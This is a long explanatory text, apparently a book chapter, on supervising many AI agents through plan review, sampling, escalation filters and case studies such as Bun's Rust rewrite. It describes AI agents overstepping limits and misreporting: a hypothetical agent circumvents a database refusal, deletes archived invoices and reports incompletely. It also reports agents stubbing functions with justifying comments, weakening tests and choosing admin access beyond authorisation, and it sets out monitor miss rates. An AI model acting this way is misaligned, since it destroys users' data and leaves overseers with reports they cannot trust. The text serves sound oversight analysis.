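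A specific question may help people more than a general invitation to revise. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps). Before making a final judgement, one group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

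Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that relied on staff opinion to choose between the two questions might pick the less effective one. Participants also saw the finished draft along with the plan, so they had more information than a manager who must decide before the work starts.

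Displaying the assumptions seems to help less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for people checking its answers. These people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. Perhaps people benefit from working out an assumption themselves but gain little from reading one the agent wrote. This is a guess, since the two experiments used different tasks, but a manager could easily act on it by working out the assumptions behind one risky step.

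### Rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of commands

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely. This is plausible, since plans arrive less often than permission prompts and contain more to disagree with, but the gap is weaker evidence of closer examination than it appears.

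Users often reject a plan just to improve it. An engineer who follows the procedure described earlier will send a plan back until it is right, and some of the changes will be matters of taste. If each version had a 39% chance of rejection, a plan would need an average of 1.6 versions to be accepted, even if none contained a serious fault.

A plan also covers many commands. Suppose a user independently rejects each permission prompt with 3% probability. Over 16 prompts, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. If a typical plan covers about 16 commands that would each have needed permission, users object to a piece of work about as often when they review the plan as when they review each command.

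Neither number measures how often users catch faulty plans. Suppose 5 in every 100 plans contain a serious fault. Users who reject 39 of the 100 might be catching all 5 faulty plans along with 34 sound ones, or they might be rejecting 39 sound plans and accepting every faulty one, so the detection rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Only a trial with faults planted in plans, like the earlier one with dangerous commands, could narrow that range.

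### A tidy-up that deletes too much

In the billing project, one agent might propose to remove duplicate customers from the database. Its plan has five steps:

1. Back up the tables of customers and current invoices.
2. Find customers who appear twice under the same tax number.
3. Move the invoices from each older record to the newer one.
4. Delete the older records.
5. Run the billing tests.

The manager sees that the agent will make a backup and keep the invoices, and approves the plan. The agent finds 1,200 duplicates and moves their current invoices. But when it tries to delete the older records, the database returns an error, because 9,600 invoices from past years, held in a separate archive, still refer to those records. To get past the error, the agent changes a database rule so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's archived invoices. Then it repeats the command, which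 now works.

The agent reports that it has removed 1,200 duplicate customers and that all the tests pass. Both statements are true, but the agent also deleted 9,600 archived invoices that were not in the backup. Like the flight computer that dropped the altitude restrictions, it did what the manager wanted and something else. A manager who checks for duplicates will find none and conclude that the work is done.

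Four additions to the plan could have exposed the problem:

| Addition | What would have happened | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A stated scope, limited to customers and current invoices | With database permissions to match, the agent could not have changed the rule for the archive | Without such permissions, the limit works only if the agent respects it |
| A checkpoint before step 4, showing how many rows the deletion would remove from each table | The manager would have seen 9,600 rows from the archive where there should have been none | A message that mentioned only the 1,200 duplicates would have looked fine |
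| A rule that departures from the plan need new approval | The agent would have had to ask before changing the database rule | The agent might have treated the change as a detail of step 4 |
| A comparison of the result with the plan | Row counts from before and after would have shown the missing invoices | The invoices would already have been gone |

The first three could have prevented the deletion. The comparison would only have revealed it afterwards, and without a backup of the archive, the manager might have been unable to undo it. In the earlier measure of control, the comparison raises S, the chance that evidence of the fault reaches the manager, but not T, the chance of stopping or undoing it.

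The manager might also have avoided the problem during planning by asking what the agent was assuming about the rest of the database in step 4. While it still had read-only access, the agent could have looked for other tables that referred to customers and added the archive to the plan.

### Comparing the work with the plan

A comparison is useful only if the plan contains checkable statements. Almost any result could fit "Tidy the customer data", but software can test "Delete the older record of each duplicate and no rows from any other table" by counting rows. Software can also compare the files an agent changed with those listed in the plan. Both checks look at what happened to the system, as Zhu and Cai recommend, without relying on the agent's account.

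The reviewer should check the work against the version of the plan that the manager approved. Anthropic advises teams to update the stored plan whenever the work departs from it, and to save the update together with the code change. This keeps the plan accurate for later readers. But if the agent in the example had added "delete linked archive records" to step 4, its work would have matched the updated plan. The approved version remains in the project's history, so a reviewer can compare both the updated plan and the work with it.

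The workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* also includes checks near the end. If a tool has failed or the agent has made a material adjustment, the agent must review what it changed before it reports. Carrying out a plan also triggers a review of the results. In the billing example, the refused deletion would have triggered the first kind of review, and the manager would have learned about the changed rule from an honest one, but only after the invoices were gone.

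Work that matches the approved plan exactly can still be wrong, because the plan itself may not match what the company asked for. For example, the company might have asked for only the invoice total to be rounded, but the manager approved a plan that rounded every line. A reviewer therefore also has to compare the result with the original request, especially if the plan was so convincing that the manager missed the mistake.

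### One plan for many agents

If the manager needs three minutes to read and question a plan, and each agent writes a new plan for every half hour of work, reviewing ten agents' plans takes the whole half hour and leaves no time for reports. If the manager also sends back 39% of all versions, reviewing the plans and their revisions takes 49 minutes for ten agents and more than eight hours for a hundred.

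Plans that cover more work reduce this load. If each plan covered four hours of work and still took three minutes to read, a manager of ten agents would spend the same 49 minutes, but only once every four hours, or a fifth of their time. A hundred agents would still require about eight hours of reading every four hours. An agent is also more likely to run into something the plan did not cover during a longer piece of work, as happened with the archive.

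The company could divide plan approval among several people. In the procedure Anthropic recommends, engineers approve routine plans, and a technical lead or architect approves those the organisation considers riskier. The manager could also let a lead agent approve the other agents' plans, but then no person would have read them.

Writing one plan for the whole team saves the most reading time. A 2,000-word plan takes about eight minutes to read at the speed used earlier, however many agents work from it. With ten agents on different tasks, it has room for 200 words on each, about enough for the five steps above and a list of tables and expected row counts. With a hundred agents, it has room for only 20 words on each, enough to say that an agent will remove duplicate customers, move their invoices and run the tests. The manager could approve that in seconds without learning how the agent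 planned to delete the duplicates.

A shared plan leaves out less when all the agents do the same work. If a hundred agents each tidied the customer records of a different regional office, a single detailed plan could describe the job in full. The manager might reasonably spend an hour reviewing it, or 36 seconds per agent. But the plan would include little about how the offices differ. If five offices kept an old archive, the plan could work in the other 95 but destroy invoices in those five.

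The agents could look for such differences before the manager approves anything. Each would read its own office's database, check whether the plan fits, and report any exception, so the manager would have five cases to study instead of a hundred. This relies on the agents recognising exceptions. A mistake in the shared plan would be worse, because every agent would repeat it. If the plan matched customers by name instead of tax number, all hundred agents would merge the accounts of different people who share a name, and every result would agree with the plan.

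## Checking the reports and work of a few agents

Once the agents have finished, the manager can check what they did instead of what they planned to do. With a hundred agents, the manager has time to spot-check only a few in each round and has to guess about the rest. The accuracy of that guess depends mainly on how many agents are at fault and how the manager picks the ones to check.

### The chance of picking a faulty agent

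Suppose m of the n agents in a team have produced faulty work, and the manager checks k agents at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k agents from n, and C(n − m, k) of them include no faulty agent. The chance of including at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a supervisor checks three randomly chosen agents in a team of ten, one of which is faulty. There are 120 possible choices, and 84 of them leave out the faulty agent, so the chance of checking it is 36/120, or 30%. In a team of a hundred with one faulty agent, the chance drops to 3%. But if ten of the hundred are faulty, the chance of checking at least one of them is 27%, nearly as high as in the small team.

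The manager may also check a faulty agent and miss the fault. If the manager notices each fault with probability D, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one in a large team is close to 1 − (1 − D × m/n)^k. The table gives exact values for three checks per round and the detection rate of 0.6 used earlier. The last column assumes that the same number of agents are faulty in all 16 half-hour rounds of a working day and that the manager makes a new choice of agents to check in each round.

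| Team | Checks a faulty agent | Recognises a fault | Recognises a fault at least once in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 1 faulty | 30% | 18% | 96% |
| 100 agents, 1 faulty | 3% | 1.8% | 25% |
| 100 agents, 10 faulty | 27% | 17% | 95% |

A small sample can therefore reveal a common fault in a large team over a few rounds. If a tenth of the agents tend to weaken any test they cannot pass, the manager will probably notice by the evening. But an agent that deletes the wrong table does it once, so the manager has only that round's 1.8% chance of catching it. Three checks rarely catch a single dangerous agent among a hundred, and the manager would need 95 checks for a 95% chance of including it. If ten agents were faulty, 25 checks would give the same chance of including at least one.

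Catching one of ten faulty agents also doesn't, by itself, fix the other nine. Each agent had only a 3% chance of being checked, so S in the earlier measure of control is 0.03 however many agents are at fault. The discovery helps with the rest if the manager can then search for the same fault in their work. Software can search a hundred agents' changes for deleted tests in minutes, but it can't easily find a misunderstood tax rule.

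### What a run of clean checks is worth

Most checks will find nothing, and the manager has to decide how reassuring that is. If a share p of the work is faulty, k random checks will all find no faults with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest fault rate still reasonably compatible with finding none. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/k when k is large, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

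After 30 clean checks, the fault rate could thus still be as high as 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. After only three, the approximation gives an upper limit of 100% and the exact calculation gives 63%, so a manager who finds no faults in three agents has learnt very little about a team of a hundred.

If the manager detects only a fraction D of faults, the limit after k clean checks becomes about 3/(kD). Thirty clean checks are then compatible with a fault rate of up to 17% if the detection rate is 60%, and up to 74% if it is the 13.6% that testers achieved on dangerous commands. The limit also applies only to work like the work in the sample, so the count should start again when the company changes the model or gives the agents a new kind of task.

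A low limit on the fault rate can still allow many faults. A hundred agents that each finish 16 pieces of work a day produce 1,600 pieces a day. At three checks a round, 300 checks take more than six days. Even if none of them finds a fault, 16 pieces a day, or 1%, could still be faulty.

Factories have long used a formal version of this method, called acceptance sampling. An inspector takes a random sample from a batch of parts and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. Before choosing a sample size, the factory works out how often it would accept batches of differing quality. Here is the same calculation for a manager who accepts a hundred pieces of work if every piece they check is sound, assuming they recognise every fault they see:

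| Faulty pieces among 100 | Accepted after 3 checks | Accepted after 25 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 75% |
| 5 | 86% | 23% |
| 10 | 73% | 5% |
| 30 | 34% | Almost never |

Comparing agent teams to a factory makes sampling look better suited to them than it is. Parts in one batch usually come off the same machine, while one agent may be changing a database as another writes a customer notice. A buyer can often replace a few defective screws, but the company can't replace an archive of invoices. When a batch fails, the factory can measure every part, while the manager has no quick way to examine the other 97 agents. Acceptance sampling suits repetitive work in which mistakes do little harm, such as converting hundreds of invoice templates to a new format.

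### Random checks and chosen checks

The manager usually has some idea where a fault would do most harm, but random checks don't use that knowledge. Suppose ten of the hundred agents can change live customer data, and a serious fault has a 60% chance of being in the work of one of these ten. If the manager checks three of the hundred agents at random, the chance of checking the faulty work is 3%. If the manager checks three of the ten instead, the chance is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

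Permissions are a good basis for choosing which agents to check, because the harness records them and the manager doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. Novelty is another, because the manager has no record to go on when an agent departs from its plan or does a kind of task that nobody on the team has done before. Past errors are a less reliable guide than they seem, because the manager knows only about errors that someone found, and an agent that nobody checks will have a clean record whatever it does.

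For the same reason, some checks have to remain random. The 60% in the example is a guess, and a manager who never opens the work of the other ninety agents will find no faults there, so the guess will seem more accurate every week. Moving one of the three checks to a random member of the ninety lowers the chance of including the fault from 18% to 12%, but gives the manager 16 random checks a day on work they would otherwise never see. If these checks found no faults for 20 working days, the rule of three would put the fault rate in that group below about 1%, provided the manager recognises a fault when they see one.

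Random checks also let the manager estimate the number of faults across the whole team, provided every agent has some chance of being checked. The riskier agents aren't representative of the rest, so the manager can weight each fault by the inverse of that agent's chance of selection. With two checks among the ten riskier agents, each has a one-in-five chance, so a fault found there counts as five. With one check among the other ninety, a fault found there counts as ninety. One round's estimate would be almost worthless because a single fault can change it so much, but the average over many rounds would be about right.

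Some developers already use AI to help choose what to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found that 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. It also found that 13% used AI to choose between whole pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that others can review before they are added to the product. Developers could test the AI's ranking by occasionally checking a random sample of what it ranked lowest.

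### The report and the work behind it

A manager can check an agent by reading its report or by examining the files, test results and database it leaves behind. In the billing example, reading a report takes about three minutes, so the manager can read ten in half an hour. If a close check of the work takes ten minutes, the manager can examine three pieces of work in the same time.

Suppose reports reveal a share r of the faults visible in the work itself. In a team of a hundred, a manager who reads ten reports has a 0.10 × r chance of seeing a given fault, and one who examines the work of three agents has a 0.03 chance. The manager will therefore find more faults by reading the ten reports if r is above 0.3.

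This favours reports too much when the important faults are missing from them. For example, the agent that deleted the archived invoices wrote a truthful report that didn't mention the deletion. For that kind of fault r is zero, and a manager could read all hundred reports without finding it. Reports are most useful for difficulties that the agent noticed and was willing to mention.

An agent's report can mislead without containing a false statement. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on software fixes that passed their tests but did not work. An agent that submits such a fix can truthfully report that all tests passed. One accurate report is also weak evidence that the next will be accurate. Zhu and Cai describe a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which agents that completed a task on some attempts were much less reliable at completing it on every attempt. Neither finding provides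 a rate of false claims that a manager could apply to a particular team.

The manager can measure that rate by opening the work behind a few reports chosen at random. Zhu and Cai ask for evidence from outside the model's own narrative on whether the work succeeded, complied with policy, and had important side effects. Suppose an agent reports that it has removed 1,200 duplicates and that all 214 tests pass. The manager can rerun the tests and confirm that there are still 214. The comparisons of changed files and row counts described earlier help check compliance and side effects, but only if the manager also counts rows in tables that the agent had no reason to touch. This step is easy to forget because nothing in the report suggests it.

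Work that leaves a clear record is easier to check, even if a weaker agent did it. Zhu and Cai point out that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of its changes may be easier to verify than a stronger agent clicking through a customer account.

### A million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), an engineer's account of a very large job, shows how these checks can fit together. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

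The job began with 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at a time. At their peak, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added just over a million lines. Assuming he read ten lines a minute, Sumner would have needed about 42 working weeks to read those lines once.

He put much of his attention into the process that produced the code. Before the agents wrote any of it, he spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read through the resulting guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. During the run he read the workflows' output for problems and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. He checked whether the reviewer agents were catching differences between the old and new code, and read "a lot" of the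 two versions side by side himself.

Two reviewer agents examined every change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Their instructions were to look for reasons the change would fail. In one case, they noticed that code which had compiled and looked plausible released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

The next step was to run Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the team could use the same tests on the old and new versions. Sumner merged the change into the main project after the suite had passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running, which a passing result does not show by itself.

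When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents began replacing troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing, and writing long comments to justify these workarounds. The problem was common enough to notice without reading everything, which fits the sampling arithmetic. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

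Rarer faults got through. By July 8 Sumner knew of 19 regressions, features that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line inside a check ran in every Zig build, but Rust drops such checks from the version that users receive, so the line silently stopped running. Reading the two versions side by side is a poor way to find this kind of fault, because the code looks the same in both.

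Another agent left a placeholder value and wrote in a comment that the right one would come in a later phase. It never did, and the limit on stored long filenames fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The placeholder and the comment were both visible in the code, but neither the reviewers nor the tests stopped the error.

| Check | What it covered | What got past it |
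|---|---|---|
| Sumner's reading | The translation guide, workflow output and part of the code | Faults in code he did not read, and some that looked right |
| Reviewer agents | Every change | The placeholder, and code that looked the same but behaved differently |
| Tests | More than a million checks of behaviour | Behaviour that no test exercised |

If the 19 regressions were in 19 different files, checking three random files would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, Sumner would have needed to check around 210 random files, which would have contained about three of the 19 regressions on average.

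Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, does not accept that the tests were good enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he asks why anyone should trust a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version to check a million lines of what he calls unreviewed code. He had fallen out with Bun's team before the rewrite, so neither man is neutral.

Kelley is right that passing tests cannot show that the new code is free of the kinds of bugs the tests missed before. But in a translation, the tests only had to show that the new version did what the old one did, and they are much better evidence for that. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that Bun used to have, although about 4% of the new code is in sections where the compiler relaxes those protections. Kelley's objection is strongest for behaviour that no test exercised, and some of the 19 regressions support it.

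The number of regressions is also a minimum, because Sumner published it six weeks before the Rust version became a regular release in August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). Claude Code had used the new version since June, apparently without much trouble, but one program uses only some of Bun's features.

Most companies would find this hard to copy. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a newsletter article for software engineers, that it takes a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner also had a complete working version to compare against, and could find and fix faults after merging the code but before releasing it. The manager of a new billing system has no old version to check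 every invoice against, and customers may pay wrong bills before anyone notices.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

When a test or a customer reveals a failure, the manager needs to find its source to decide what else to check. The agent whose work fails may not be the one that made the mistake. Suppose one agent replaces a difficult tax calculation with a stub that returns zero. The failure appears later, in invoices produced by a second agent's code, and a manager who reads only the second agent's report will be checking the wrong agent's work.

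If every agent saves its changes separately, software can find where a failure began by testing the version in the middle of the project's history, keeping the half in which the failure first appears, and repeating. The Bun translation had 6,502 sets of saved changes, so 13 tests would be enough, because 2¹³ is 8,192.

This search requires a test that reproduces the failure and versions that run. None of the new code worked for the first days of the translation, so a search through that period would have found nothing. The search also identifies the change that made the failure appear, which may not be the original mistake. If the tax stub did no harm until a second agent started using it, the search would identify the second agent's change, and the manager would have to trace the calculation back to the stub.

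A language model could instead read the team's logs and identify the agent at fault. Before relying on its answers, the manager should test it on failures with a known cause, which the company could create by planting faults. A confident but wrong answer would be worse than none, because the manager would direct extra checks at the wrong agent.

Knowing which agent made a mistake may also matter less than knowing why. The 64 agents in the Bun translation ran on the same model and followed the same guide, and Sumner changed the workflow's instructions where he could instead of repairing code by hand. When a stub was found, the useful next step was to check everything written under the same instruction, whichever agent wrote it. To do this for the billing system, the company would have to store the instructions and model version with each piece of work.

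### When a whole firm reviews less

Sumner supervised closely for 11 days, on a project he had created. Over a longer period and across many people, review can become less thorough without anyone deciding that it should. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

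The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
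| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If the shares and the total have the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests in total than before. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully before approving them, but the records can't show that.

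AI-written work received at least as much human attention as other work by the same author in the same month. After the target was set, people were about as likely to review it, wrote about 9% more comments on it, and took about 20% longer to approve it after the first human review. The decline therefore seems to come more from the volume of work than from people approving AI's code with little scrutiny. Towards the end, however, the company began reviewing and approving some pull requests automatically.

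The available measures of quality held steady. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The share of reversed changes could also stay flat while quality falls, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it. If faults became 20% more common and the share of faults that people noticed fell by a sixth, the number of reversals per change would stay the same.

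Other evidence suggests that review is least common where people rely most on automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in general use, so part of the difference predates them.

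*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI on open-source projects, contributors with no established ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for work by people alone. This makes a low review rate more worrying, because it suggests that people don't save their attention for the riskiest changes. The paper recommends that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The manager of the billing project could use that record to choose where to make the random checks.

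## Letting agents and filters decide what reaches the manager

Random checks rarely catch a single faulty agent among a hundred, so the manager of a large team needs a way to be alerted to doubtful cases. In the earlier worked example, escalation kept the chance of controlling a serious fault at 43% at any team size, provided the manager could keep up. Their ability to keep up depends largely on how many harmless cases are escalated along with the faults.

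### Three sources of escalation

A fixed rule sends the manager every case of a certain kind, such as any command that changes the live customer database. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing such checkpoints into an application's specification, next to the limits on what its agents may do at all. Separate software enforces the specification, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agents' self-restraint. A rule remains equally reliable however many actions the agents take, but it covers only the cases its author anticipated.

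An agent can also ask the manager a question unprompted. This can save the manager a lot of work, because the agent knows what it was trying to do and can say what is unclear. But the agent has to notice that something is unclear.

The third source is a filter, a separate program or model that examines each action and flags the ones that look dangerous. It can catch actions that no rule covers and that the agent was not uncertain about, but it also misses some dangerous actions and flags some safe ones.

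A rule, a question from the agent, or a filter could have alerted the manager before the agent deleted 9,600 archived invoices. A rule requiring permission to change the database's own rules would have stopped the agent, but no one had written one. The agent had a good opportunity to ask when the database refused the deletion, but it treated the refusal as an obstacle to get past. A filter might have flagged the change as destructive, or it might have let the change through because the manager had approved a plan that included deleting customers.

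### How many flags a team produces

The manager's load is a product of three numbers:

escalations per hour = agents × actions per hour × share flagged

Suppose each agent on the billing project takes 200 actions an hour. This is ten times the rate used in the earlier low estimate, but it is plausible for an agent that works without a break.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the share of actions flagged when a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In a test on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, a quick first pass flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and a slower second look at those flags cut the share to 0.4%. The table shows what would happen if a filter sent all its flags to the manager, who needed three minutes for each.

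| Share of actions flagged | Ten agents: flags per hour | Time to handle them | A hundred agents: flags per hour | Time to handle them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 6 minutes | 20 | 1 hour |
| 0.4% | 8 | 24 minutes | 80 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 20 | 1 hour | 200 | 10 hours |
| 8.5% | 170 | 8.5 hours | 1,700 | 85 hours |

A manager who did nothing but answer flags from a hundred agents could handle one action in a thousand. The workable share is lower, because queues build up well before a manager is fully busy. When a team grows tenfold, the share of actions flagged has to fall to a tenth to keep the manager's load the same, so a flagging rule that suits ten agents can overwhelm the manager of a hundred.

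### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous actions are rare, and a filter that seldom makes a mistake still makes many when it examines 20,000 actions an hour. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, R the share of dangerous actions that the filter flags, and F the share of harmless ones that it flags. Then:

share of alarms that are real = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

With both passes, Anthropic's filter flagged 83% of dangerous actions in a small test and 0.4% of harmless ones. Nobody knows p for the billing project, so the table uses three values for a team of a hundred.

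| Dangerous actions | Real alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 166 | 79 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 80 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 | 80 | 2% |

Better agents would move the team to a lower row of the table. False alarms would stay at about 80 an hour, and real alarms would become harder to find among them.

Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's first pass missed 6.6% of dangerous actions, and the two passes together missed 17%. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, adding the second pass spares a manager of a hundred agents about 1,620 false alarms an hour, but lets one more dangerous action through about every five hours. Catching that action with the first pass alone would take the manager nearly 400 hours of reading false alarms. Some mistakes would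 be worth that much work to prevent, but one manager can't do nearly 400 hours of reading every five hours.

A stream of false alarms also makes the manager less likely to believe a real one. In the threshold model used earlier, a manager who knew that only 2% of alarms were real would recognise about 17% of the real ones. The filter and the manager together would stop 0.83 × 0.17, or 14%, of dangerous actions. If the filter blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 83%. A manager who feared a missed danger more than a needless refusal would do better, but asking a person to confirm each alarm can still let through dangerous actions that the filter alone would have blocked.

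### How auto mode handles a flagged action

Auto mode blocks an action first and involves the user only if blocking doesn't resolve the matter. Fixed rules still apply before the filter. According to Anthropic's documentation, actions the user has forbidden stay forbidden, and actions the user has asked to see still produce a prompt.

Many actions never reach the filter. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so Claude Code allows them, along with specific commands the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because someone can review them later in version control, which records every change. The filter checks most of what remains, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

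The filter checks whether an action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and whether the user authorised it. Authorisation matters because the agent is usually trying to do the task but exceeds what the user allowed. In one internal case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The filter detected the mismatch. It uses the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to accept a bad decision.

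When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user for permission. A false alarm therefore usually adds one more attempt. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In an automated run with nobody to ask, it stops the process instead.

These limits reduce the manager's load. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would collect 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, which would take 25 hours at 200 actions an hour. A hundred agents would together return to the manager about four times an hour, instead of producing 80 flags an hour. This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, which they probably aren't. An agent whose task requires a step that the filter tends to block could reach three blocks in a row within minutes.

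Returning to manual approval also makes the manager judge commands one at a time, which people do badly. It would make more sense for the manager to read what the agent has been doing and ask whether its task needs different permissions, since repeated blocks suggest a problem with the agent's behavior or its permissions.

### Tests of auto mode

In the experiment with 1,053 testers described earlier, the filter blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. In Anthropic's case-by-case comparison, the filter blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers rejected only six that the filter had allowed.

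The testers caught only those six of the 116 commands the filter missed. Requiring both the filter and the tester to approve every command would therefore have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had recognised the missed commands as well as they recognised the rest, they would have caught about 16, so the two checks seem to have struggled with some of the same cases.

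How often the filter misses depends on the test:

| Cases | Who ran the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands, one for each of 1,053 testers | Anthropic, with testers from a research vendor | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, an AI safety company, with Anthropic | 12%, then 7% after changes to the filter |

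The 52 real actions come closest to what a manager would face, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. Clear instructions about what an agent may not do should therefore help the filter as well as the agent.

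To measure the filter's miss rate, a company would have to plant dangerous actions in a test environment, as Anthropic did. A sample of the actions the filter lets through would contain too few dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter misses 17% of those, about one in 59,000 of the allowed actions is dangerous.

Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 out of 10 for harm. Harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

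Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the difference among all sessions could be smaller or larger. For example, if each mode had produced 20 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems had flagged 833 auto mode sessions and 317 manual ones, the percentages would still have been 2.4% and 6.3%.

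Manual approval may also have involved little checking in practice. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had created standing rules that let through all or nearly all shell commands. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside. The comparison is therefore probably between the filter and what people actually do, so it doesn't show that the filter is better than a careful person.

Anthropic's engineers call auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment if people review a few important changes with time to think, but it would be poor advice if it meant answering another hundred prompts.

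### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Companies that run driverless taxis have relied on escalation for years. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, it sends a request to a remote human assistant and can accept or reject the advice. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

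That makes one assistant for every 43 cars, although the 3,000 include cars that were parked or charging. The ratio is possible because an assistant attends only to cars that request help. The ratio doesn't show how capable the cars are, since nobody outside the companies knows how often they request help. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that it asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often this happens, and that all seven refused to answer.

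The person who answers can also be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In terms of the measure of control, the request reached a person, but that person did not recognise the danger.

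### When the traffic lights went out

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait until someone answers.

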